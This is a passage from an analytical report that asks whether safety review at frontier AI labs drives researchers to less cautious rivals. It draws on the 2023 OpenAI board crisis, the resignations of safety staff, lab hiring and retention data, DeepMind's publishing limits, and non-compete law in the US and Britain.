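A public demo of Meena would have been riskier, because Meena was far smaller than LaMDA and its developers hadn't yet built LaMDA's safety filter. Even with much newer technology, Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after users reported disturbing replies. An embarrassing demo in 2020 could have made Google more cautious and driven the two researchers out sooner, while a successful one would have given Google two more years of feedback. Quartz quoted Deborah Raji, a researcher who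 specialises in auditing AI, as saying that Google's tight control of the later invitation-only tests allowed only a "skewed understanding" of how the system worked.

Putting the chatbot into Google Assistant to keep the two researchers who built it could easily have done more harm than losing them. If it had seriously hurt one in 100,000 of Assistant's 500 million monthly users, it would have hurt 5,000 people. Google would probably have added safeguards that Character.AI lacked, but they would have had to be very good to make up for such a large audience.

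An early launch might also have started the race sooner. ChatGPT made Google hurry in 2022, and a popular Google chatbot in 2020 could have made OpenAI and Microsoft hurry at a time when developers knew less about controlling these models. Anyone who argues that safety review does harm by driving builders away also has to consider what a lab would have to release to keep them.

Google could instead have promised a public demo once LaMDA reached a certain safety score, since the team was already developing a way to measure its safety when Pichai asked the two researchers to stay. As far as anyone has reported, he asked them to carry on without telling them what would be good enough. They might have turned down the conditional offer too, but it would have given them a target, and Google would not have had to release anything it considered unsafe.

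## OpenAI's staff revolt and the departures of the cautious

Google let two star researchers leave in 2021 without promising to release their chatbot. Two years later, OpenAI's board gave way within days when almost all the company's employees threatened to quit. Because the threat worked, hardly anyone had to leave. Many of the people who have left OpenAI and its rivals complained instead that their employer wasn't careful enough.

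### How Microsoft's job offer beat the board

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, from the board. Brockman then quit. The board had unusual powers, and nobody inside the company ranked above it. Salib (2024) explains in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that a nonprofit wholly controlled the business and that most of its directors had no financial stake in it. Their main duty was to make sure that AGI, meaning AI as capable as people, would be safe.

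On Sunday, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, promised jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed their decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although as a director he had helped to dismiss Altman.

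An engineer who resigns alone has to find a job and loses colleagues and an unfinished project. One who followed Altman to Microsoft would have kept the same boss and nearly the same team, and Microsoft already supplied OpenAI with hardware. Each signature also made the next one safer, because the signer was less likely to move alone. In Gehlbach's model, people lose something by leaving, and Microsoft had removed most of that loss for OpenAI's staff.

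The directors held out through Monday and were prepared to find out whether staff would leave. If the staff had left, the board would have overseen about two dozen people while everyone else built similar models at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. Even directors who cared only about safety therefore had a reason to back down, unless they thought the upheaval itself would slow AI down.

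Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concludes that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, whom investors were thought to prefer, replaced Sutskever and two independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

The staff revolt at OpenAI is the clearest known case of an AI company's leaders giving way because they feared losing the people who build its systems, which is one step in the departure argument. The revolt would barely show up in data on moves between labs.

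Probably not all 747 signers would have moved, since they wouldn't have had to leave if the threat worked. Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended it, so they had good reason to want Altman back whatever they thought about safety. The board was also under pressure from investors, who were exploring legal action, and from customers, some of whom had begun talking to rivals.

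### What the dispute was about

The board said it fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It had not blocked a model. Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, told staff the next day that the decision was not a response to OpenAI's safety practices. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, also denied that a specific disagreement over safety was the cause.

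Toner gave a somewhat different account on a podcast in 2024. She said Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety was at least part of the problem, because a board can't oversee processes it has been misled about.

The directors explained very little at the time, and the staff objected in their letter to how the board had handled the dismissal. A board that showed employees an alarming test result and asked for a three-month delay might keep the support of far more of them. Other employers could still try to recruit them, though. Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who applied, and Mustafa Suleyman, then running a rival called Inflection, wrote "Come run with us!"

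The crisis shows that if builders revolted against a safety review and a rich company offered to hire all of them, the highest check inside an AI lab might last less than a week. It doesn't show that builders will revolt against such a review.

### The exit that created Anthropic

In December 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped lead the work on GPT-3. He has since said the group believed that models would keep improving as they got bigger, but that making them bigger was not enough without work on safety. Some of Anthropic's founders had therefore built OpenAI's models and left to start a lab they meant to be more careful, which is the opposite of what the departure argument predicts.

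It's harder to say whether this made AI safer. In the earlier two-lab example, a builder who moves from the fast lab to the cautious one removes 1.3 units of harm, so 50 builders who leave the fast lab to start a new cautious one remove 65 units. But if the new lab also hires 100 people who would otherwise have worked outside AI, they add 70 units, and total harm ends up 5 units higher than before. Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, so a net increase in harm is a real possibility.

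### The safety staff who gave up in 2024

When OpenAI set up its superalignment team in 2023, it publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned the following May and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

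Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had quit in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. He later started the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at the company. He had thought about leaving before the board crisis. The staff's threats to quit in 2023 helped force out the safety-focused directors, and he said their removal "sort of sealed the deal".

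Kokotajlo's figures are a former employee's estimate, and he said he couldn't speak for everyone who had left. Some may simply have wanted a change. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also left, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and departed about six months later for a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Some of those who stayed at OpenAI continued similar projects on other teams. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record. Critics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun consider the fears about AGI overblown, and if they are right, the departures mattered less.

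Salib treats the resignations themselves as evidence that OpenAI had given up on safety. He says it was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI safety, so people who took the danger seriously would otherwise have stayed. This seems too strong, because Leike could continue that work at Anthropic, perhaps with more computing power. But Leike and Sutskever could have had well-paid jobs at OpenAI making models more capable, so it's unlikely they left because the company no longer had any use for them.

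In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team. A policy researcher who had worked closely with him soon resigned too, and told colleagues that Brundage's departure and the end of the team were part of the reason. When safety staff leave, their colleagues may follow even if managers do nothing further.

### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

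OpenAI broke up another group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, according to Gizmodo. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July. Days later, news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title had just been expanded to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis.

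Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. Dylan Scandinaro stopped leading the Preparedness team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reported in a correction that this was the only change to the team.

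Not all of these departures can be counted as protests. OpenAI's chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer left around the same time, and one of Axios' sources called the turnover an overdue clear-out of weak leaders. There is no public sign that Heidecke left because somebody overruled him.

Brockman defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", CTech reported. This argument resembles the third position, in which builders and reviewers work towards the same limit. But when one executive is responsible for both research and safety, a reviewer who wants to stop a project has to persuade a boss who wants the project to succeed.

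The early evidence doesn't show that OpenAI stopped being careful. In August, weeks after Heidecke left, it paused some of its training, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's threshold policy was one of the reasons. A good reason to have written rules is that they can stay in force after the people who applied them leave.

### The resignations of September 2026

Three more researchers went public in September 2026. The details below come from *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), and *谷歌研究员离职警告* (凤凰网, 2026).

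| Researcher | Job | Stated reason for leaving | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Pre-training at Anthropic, and before that at OpenAI | Both companies are racing irresponsibly towards AI that improves itself | Out of the industry |
| Joe Benton | Safety research at Anthropic | Competition makes labs neglect safety, and outsiders can't see what they are doing | METR |
| Josh Engels | AGI safety at Google DeepMind | The risks of advanced AI have become too high | METR, after turning down Anthropic and OpenAI |

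Engels put the chance that AI would cause "immense harm" within five years alarmingly high, and many reports repeated the warning, including Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (2026). According to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026), a colleague, Bilal Chughtai, also left DeepMind, fearing that AI was progressing faster than research on how to control it.

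Coxon matters most to the departure argument because he was a builder. He had worked on pre-training for about three years, and any leading lab would presumably have wanted to hire him. He went from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left the industry, and neither move fits the claim that frustrated builders look for labs with fewer checks.

Coxon also gave up Anthropic shares by leaving after only four months, two months before he would have received them, although he kept his stake in OpenAI, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Better release review at Anthropic might not have kept him, because no single company's reviewers can slow the whole race.

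One builder's example proves little, but others seem to share some of his concerns. By July, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. It isn't clear how many of them were builders, but if even a few hundred were, a lab that weakens its checks to please impatient builders risks upsetting many cautious ones.

The effect of Coxon's exit depends on who replaces him. In the two-lab example, a builder who leaves the cautious lab and the industry removes 0.7 units of harm. An equally productive replacement adds the 0.7 back. If the replacement also worries less about risk and argues for looser rules, the world could be worse off than if Coxon had stayed. Benton writes that many safety researchers face the same problem and fear that "less conscientious people" will take over if they quit.

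### What a lab loses when cautious people go

Most of the safety staff who left were researchers who developed the methods reviewers use, and only some had a say in releases. Losing either group can weaken a lab's checks.

If each of 30 safety staff independently has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw in a plan, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. With 16 people, it is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. So a fall in staff like the one Kokotajlo described could double the number of flaws that nobody notices. Colleagues who use the same tests tend to miss the same things, so the real increase would probably be smaller, unless the best people left first.

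Losing reviewers can be as serious as losing builders. In the two-lab example, adversarial review lowers harm per researcher at the cautious lab from 1 to 0.7. If half the reviewers leave and take half the benefit with them, the figure rises to 0.85, which adds 15 units of harm across 100 researchers. At a lab with ten reviewers, five resignations would therefore do about as much damage as 12 builders moving to the fast lab.

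Departures also change what the remaining staff see as normal. Kokotajlo warned that the majority view at a company shapes what people there consider reasonable, and each cautious person who leaves makes the majority a little more comfortable with the risks. Coxon described a different effect on those who stay. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, he said that many of his colleagues agreed the industry was on a dangerous path, but had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could.

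The people who leave have often tried to change things first. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher, spent months urging Google DeepMind to put stronger limits on its deal with the Pentagon before he quit. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 after complaining of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’*, 2026). As in Hirschman's worry about schools, the lab loses the people most willing to complain.

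These departures gave cautious researchers much less power than OpenAI's staff had when they threatened to leave in 2023. Microsoft could hire all of those staff at once and let them continue much the same work. No employer could do that for a lab's safety staff, and METR's team inside Anthropic has just six members. Kokotajlo said people had been "individually giving up", which a company can easily survive. Some managers may even be glad to see a persistent critic go. The July letter had more signatures than the one that brought Altman back, but its signers worked for several companies and had no employer like Microsoft ready to hire them.

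Some researchers have spoken out and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* contrasts Coxon, who no longer accepted the argument that a worse company would take over if Anthropic stopped, with Hubinger, who still found it good enough to keep working. A warning from someone who still has access to the models may be more valuable than one from someone who has just quit, as long as the employer tolerates it.

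### Whether leavers do more good outside

A common reply is that these people still contribute to safety by watching the labs from outside. Benton, who makes this argument himself, thinks governments won't restrain AI while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies", and he wants to show at METR that independent checks can work. Engels plans to study why models act against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards are enough.

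The reply is fairly convincing in their case. A small organisation that examines several labs may gain more from two experienced researchers than a large company loses when they leave. The researchers also know where to look, since they have seen how staff run tests and which results people argue about. An outside evaluator also doesn't depend on the lab for a salary or a promotion.

It works less well for some of the others. When Leike moved to Anthropic, he went from one company's safety team to another's, and no outsider gained any access. Anthropic already had more people who thought as he did, so his work there may even have removed less risk than it would have at OpenAI, if OpenAI had given him the computing power he wanted.

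Former employees can also draw attention to the problem. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. Timing probably explains much of this attention. Fortune (2026) points out that Geoffrey Hinton had no public backlash against AI to build on when he left Google in May 2023, and that much of the public saw the 2024 resignations from OpenAI as an internal company matter. By the spring of 2026, US opinion had turned against data centres, so Coxon had a more receptive audience.

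Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. By the end of September, AI companies were discussing whether to audit each other, and by mid-October six of them had signed an accord with the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

But the resignations may not have caused any of this. Anthropic had probably spent more than four days preparing such a detailed promise, and the labs already had to answer for the summer's hacking incidents. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers asking governments and other outsiders to impose limits that the labs felt unable to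 impose alone.

Outside scrutiny also depends on what the labs allow, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. A former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly, too. Within a year, most of what Benton remembers about Anthropic's models will be about ones the company has replaced, while a reviewer who stayed could be testing the next one before its release.

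## Where researchers go when they change labs

Most researchers who change labs do so without a public letter or a news story, so the famous departures may not be typical. The best recent count comes from Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the market for technical staff. Nolan (2026) reported the company's findings in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. It included research scientists, machine-learning engineers and "members of technical staff", a catch-all title at several labs, but not managers, executives, interns or non-technical staff. Its totals may be too low because not everyone has a public profile.

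Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, presumably to places such as Microsoft, startups and universities.

Zeki also compared how many people each lab hired with how many it lost. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind hired about 12 per departure in the second quarter of 2023 but about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, which wasn't over when Zeki compiled its data.

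### Towards caution or away from it

These moves support the departure argument only if the researchers went to less cautious labs. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, such as how thoroughly they test for dangerous abilities. The table shows the overall scores, from 0 (F) to 4 (A), alongside Zeki's figures and an older retention measure from SignalFire (2025), an investment firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles.

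| Lab | Safety score | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in technical staff since 2022 | Recruits still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 22 | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 5.7 | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | about 2 | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 3 | not published | 64% (whole company) |

Of the four labs, Anthropic has the highest safety score and the most hires per departure. If strict safety checks drove many researchers away, Anthropic should have trouble hiring and keeping them. But four labs are too few to establish a pattern. Even if safety had nothing to do with hiring, the rankings on these two measures would agree this closely one time in six.

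A high score doesn't mean that a lab uses adversarial review, either. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear who at DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

The 60% of DeepMind's leavers who went to three other labs moved slightly towards caution on average. Of all the leavers, 39% went to the two labs with higher scores than DeepMind's, and 21% went to Meta, whose score is much lower. Weighted by the number of people, the three labs average 2.10, compared with DeepMind's 2.01. If the other 40% went to organisations that would average less than 1.87, the overall movement was away from caution. That is quite possible, since a new startup may have no published safety practice.

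Zeki's regional figures are just as mixed. DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but its share had fallen to 18.6% by 2025–26. The main gainers were Anthropic, which the experts scored highest, and the French company Mistral, which they scored lowest, at 0.33. Nolan gives no figure for moves to Elon Musk's xAI, which scored 0.65 and would be an obvious choice for a builder who wanted fewer checks.

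The index is only a rough guide to caution, because it also covers topics such as user privacy, watermarks and military contracts. Its risk assessment category is closer to release review. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each got a C+ in that category, and Meta got a D+. By that standard, a builder who moves from DeepMind to OpenAI or Anthropic faces about the same amount of testing. The experts also saw no evidence from after 3 June 2026, so they couldn't consider OpenAI's August pause or Google's transfer of its risk specialists.

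The scores also don't measure harm. Anthropic may be more careful than DeepMind with each model and still create more risk if its models are more capable, and hiring talented researchers makes them more capable.

SignalFire's 2025 report shows a much stronger flow towards Anthropic, the lab with the best score. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire acknowledged that a large, long-established team like DeepMind's could be expected to lose people. SignalFire (2026) has no comparable figures for individual labs, so it doesn't show whether the flow has continued.

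### How growth flatters a lab

Fast growth inflates the number of hires per departure. If a lab grows by a share g in a year and loses a share d of its staff, then

hires per departure = 1 + g/d

Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 people and lose 10 of them. One grows by 150%, so it hires 160 people, or 16 per departure. The other grows by 10%, so it hires 20 people, or 2 per departure. The first lab looks eight times better on hires per departure, even though staff are equally likely to leave either lab.

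DeepMind's score could therefore have fallen from 12 to 2 even if its departure rate didn't rise. A lab that loses 5% of its staff every year scores 12 in a year when it grows by 55% and 2 in a year when it grows by 5%.

Growth doesn't explain everything. By the same formula, Anthropic lost about 7 people in 2025 for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic, it would still have made only 8.4 hires per departure. These are rough estimates, because Zeki's growth rates are averages since 2022. A fast-growing lab also has many recent recruits, who have a reason to stay until they receive their first shares. Jacob Coxon gave up his shares when he left Anthropic after four months.

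The two-year retention figures avoid most of this problem and are more favorable to DeepMind, which kept 78% of its recruits, a share almost as high as Anthropic's and well above OpenAI's. But SignalFire relied on what people wrote on LinkedIn, and its figures predate the departures of the past 18 months.

### Meta's recruiting drive

The clearest move to a less cautious lab came in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new group to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On one Friday in June, Meta hired four OpenAI researchers, including the head of OpenAI's perception team, according to Fortune (2025).

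Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) used software to search press reports for named researchers who had moved directly between leading labs. It found 41 moves by late August 2026, including 24 to Meta, 13 of them in June 2025. Another Keenable search, *frontier lab talent flows*, found 50 moves and a peak in July, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. Both searches show the same burst of hiring, and the most common move in the larger count was from OpenAI to Meta.

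The direction of the moves fits the departure argument, since Meta had a D in the previous edition of the safety index and OpenAI had a C+. The motive probably doesn't fit, because a builder could accept an offer as large as Meta's without any grievance against reviewers. Meta reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a few cases billions, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026).

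The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reported that two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Knight had come to Meta from xAI, so he went back to OpenAI after trying two labs with weaker safety practices. In Keenable's count, all six moves to OpenAI and five of the seven to Anthropic were in 2026, after Meta's hiring drive had slowed.

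Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, according to a news extract on OODA Loop. He said staff were staying anyway. Zeki's figure of 22 hires per departure in 2025 supports that claim, so a cautious lab may not always have to outbid its rivals to keep its engineers.

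### Money, shares and computing power

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the reasons for the recent departures included large cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. They did not mention safety review as a reason.

*Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) comes closest to supporting the departure argument. Current and former employees routinely described Google to Kahn as bureaucratic and highly risk-averse, a complaint Noam Shazeer is thought to have made years earlier. But Google's defenders told Kahn that the company has billions of users and large profits to protect. A company can be slow to release products for those reasons even if its safety reviewers rarely object.

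Researchers also move for more computing power, more say over what a lab builds, or the freedom to use their preferred methods, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Some want to make money soon because they expect AI to take over much of their work. Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for money rather than the mission. If he is right, some of the movement towards Anthropic has little to do with its caution.

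Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, lost several founding researchers to OpenAI in January 2026. By then it had released only one product, to a limited group, so reviewers had very little to block. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and the startup may also have had trouble getting enough chips. By the summer, four of its co-founders had left within a year. Since a lab with hardly anything to review had this much turnover, departures from other labs are not enough to show that review drives researchers away.

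A lab's caution can also attract people. In *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, Nolan (2025) thought that Anthropic's commitment to safety had drawn some top engineers, and named Jan Leike as an example. SignalFire put more emphasis on other attractions, including autonomy, flexible work and Claude's popularity among developers. Leike was a safety researcher, so his move is weak evidence about what attracts people who build AI systems.

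### DeepMind's limits on publishing

DeepMind's publication rules offer a rough test of whether review drives scientists away. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members before they could publish (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reprints part of the article). The report was based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

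DeepMind's publication review had a commercial purpose, which was to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. Scientists also found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in DeepMind's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

At least one talented researcher left DeepMind over its rules for approving papers. Nicholas Carlini, who studied the security of AI systems, wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, until he could no longer effectively do the work he thought most important. But the rules held back research into security flaws, and Carlini went to Anthropic, which had a higher safety score than DeepMind.

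The number of others who left for this reason is harder to determine. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline in DeepMind's hiring coincided with the tighter rules, but the published ratios are for 2023 and 2026, so they don't show whether the decline sped up in 2025. Meta also began its recruiting drive about two months after the Financial Times article, and DeepMind was moving its researchers onto Gemini. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab were "suddenly" told to build products for Google. They were leaving to avoid shipping products, which is the opposite of the reason the departure argument gives for builders leaving.

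If the embargo drove people out, the losses should be heaviest in generative AI, and there is some sign of this. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which also handle images or sound) made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year but only 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. But language-model specialists are also the people rivals most want to hire, so many of them would probably have left without an embargo.

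Nolan calls this a net loss of language-model specialists, which is probably wrong. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 departures, so their number grew even though their share of the staff fell.

DeepMind's science teams also lost researchers. Of the 29 people named on the paper about AlphaFold2, its protein-folding system, 13 have left. DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects in the year to July 2026, which could easily have been a stronger reason to leave than any publishing rule.

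Anyone who left mainly to publish more about building language models may have been disappointed. OpenAI and Anthropic also guard these details, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October report showed. Researchers who build models may also resent a delay that only protects Google's profits but accept the same delay if they believe it protects the public. Their reaction to the embargo therefore can't tell us how they would react to a safety review.

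### How much harm the known moves could do

The figures don't show why people leave, but they allow a rough estimate of how much harm the departures could do. SignalFire's two-year retention rate of 78% means a loss of about 12% a year, or about 120 people from a lab of 1,000 researchers. If 21% of them went to a less cautious lab, as 21% of DeepMind's leavers did by joining Meta, that would be about 25 people a year.

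In the earlier two-lab example, a lab of this size would have to lose about 230 researchers because of review before the extra harm cancelled the benefit. At 25 a year, this would take about nine years, even if review had caused every move. If the 40% with unknown destinations had also all gone to less cautious labs, it would take about three years.

These estimates depend on invented figures for harm and on the assumption that all researchers are equally productive. If each departing researcher did the work of five average ones, 46 departures would be enough, and the nine years would fall to less than two. The departure argument is therefore much more plausible for a few highly productive researchers than for ordinary staff.

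### What the counts leave out

Zeki doesn't separate builders from safety staff, so it counts a safety researcher who leaves DeepMind for similar work at Anthropic the same way as an engineer who leaves because they want to release products sooner. Because it excludes managers, it may also miss people like Leike, who ran a team at OpenAI.

Keenable's count leaves out people who found a company or quit the industry, so it would have excluded Shazeer and De Freitas, whose case supports the departure argument, and Coxon, whose case counts against it.

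None of the counts records why people moved, and they can't include people who never applied. A builder who hears that Anthropic's reviews are slow might go straight from university to xAI. The less cautious lab would then have gained a builder because of review, but Anthropic's retention would still look excellent. Other builders may refuse to apply to xAI because it has so few checks, and nobody knows which group is larger.

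### A dataset that would settle it

To test the argument properly, researchers would need a record for each builder at several labs, including builders who stayed. It would show what the person worked on, whether reviewers delayed or blocked that work, for how long, and on what grounds. It would also list competing job offers, with the pay and the date any shares vested. For those who left, it would include where they went and the reasons they gave in a confidential interview, preferably a year later, when they would feel less pressure to be polite.

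The most useful study would compare builders at the same lab whose projects were similar except that reviewers delayed one of them. Threshold policies create such pairs when one model scores just above a limit and another just below it. If builders on the delayed project leave more often, and more of them go to less cautious labs, review is probably the cause.

If 10% of builders normally leave in a year and a delay raises that to 15%, a study would need about 680 builders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Colleagues also tend to leave together, as when two other AlphaFold researchers followed John Jumper to Anthropic, so the study would actually need more. Few labs have that many builders with delayed projects, so several would have to pool their records.

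Outsiders could trace the careers of researchers at Western labs without the labs' help, as researchers at the Hoover Institution did for 356 people listed as authors on seven papers by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Reports such as OpenAI's on GPT-4, which listed contributors by team, would help to distinguish people who build models from safety staff. Data on delays and job offers would still have to come from the labs' own records. To reach people who never applied, researchers could survey new PhD graduates about which labs they had ruled out and why.

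## Whether law can hold researchers or make their leaving matter less

A researcher can leave a Californian lab and start at a rival within days, whatever their contract says, while the same move from Google DeepMind in London can take a year. If strict review drives researchers away, governments could let labs keep them from joining rivals for longer. Governments could also require every lab to run similar reviews, so that it matters less where a researcher works.

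### Non-compete clauses in the United States

A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining or founding a rival for a set time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most of them since the nineteenth century. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids any contract to the extent that it stops someone from working in a lawful profession, trade or business. An amendment in force since 2024 applies this to every non-compete clause in an employment contract, "no matter how narrowly tailored", so even a three-month ban on joining one named competitor would be void.

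The exceptions are narrow. National Law Review lists the sale of a business, the end of a partnership and the end of someone's interest in a limited liability company. A lab that buys a startup may therefore be able to restrict the founders who sold it, but not the engineers it hires.

According to the employment law firm Littler, another 2024 change bars employers from trying to enforce a void clause even if the worker signed it and did the job outside California, and lets the worker sue and recover legal fees. Merely putting a void clause in a contract can count as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Vaquill AI's guide to the statutes (2026).

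The US Federal Trade Commission's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026) records its failed attempt to ban nearly all non-compete clauses. The commission proposed the rule in January 2023 and issued a final version in May 2024. A Texas court blocked it nationwide that August, two weeks before it would have taken effect. The commission voted 3–1 to drop its appeals in September 2025 and deleted the rule in February 2026. It now brings cases against individual employers instead, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

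That leaves the matter to the states, which are moving in opposite directions. Since July 2025, Florida has allowed non-compete clauses of up to four years for people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county, as almost any AI researcher would. The Florida Senate's *2025 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2025) says employers can also keep paying someone for up to four years on condition that they work for nobody else. Morgan Lewis' *Florida's New CHOICE Act Authorizes Garden Leave* (2025) notes that courts must issue injunctions to enforce agreements that meet the law's conditions, which removes much of judges' usual discretion.

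Washington, where Microsoft is based, is moving towards California's position. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) takes effect on 30 June 2027 and, according to Faegre Drinker, voids all non-compete agreements for employees and contractors in the state. Until then, employers can still use them for employees who earn at least $126,858.83 a year, a threshold given in National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). Non-competes cannot bind employees who earn less than that, but these employees are the least likely to be building advanced AI.

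### DeepMind and the British rules

British courts treat a non-compete clause as unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. But few researchers want to challenge a clause in court, because the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) raises the concern that workers obey clauses that no court would uphold. It estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete clause, typically lasting around six months. Over 40% of contracts for people earning £100,000 or more include one, compared with 20 to 30% for lower earners.

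TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that DeepMind uses noncompete clauses on researchers whom rivals want, especially those working on Gemini. Business Today (2025) reported that the clauses commonly last six months, and a year for some senior researchers. Some researchers spend this time on garden leave, a notice period in which they are paid but may not work for anyone else. One former employee said few companies would hire someone who couldn't start for a year, which is "forever in AI". Google called its terms standard.

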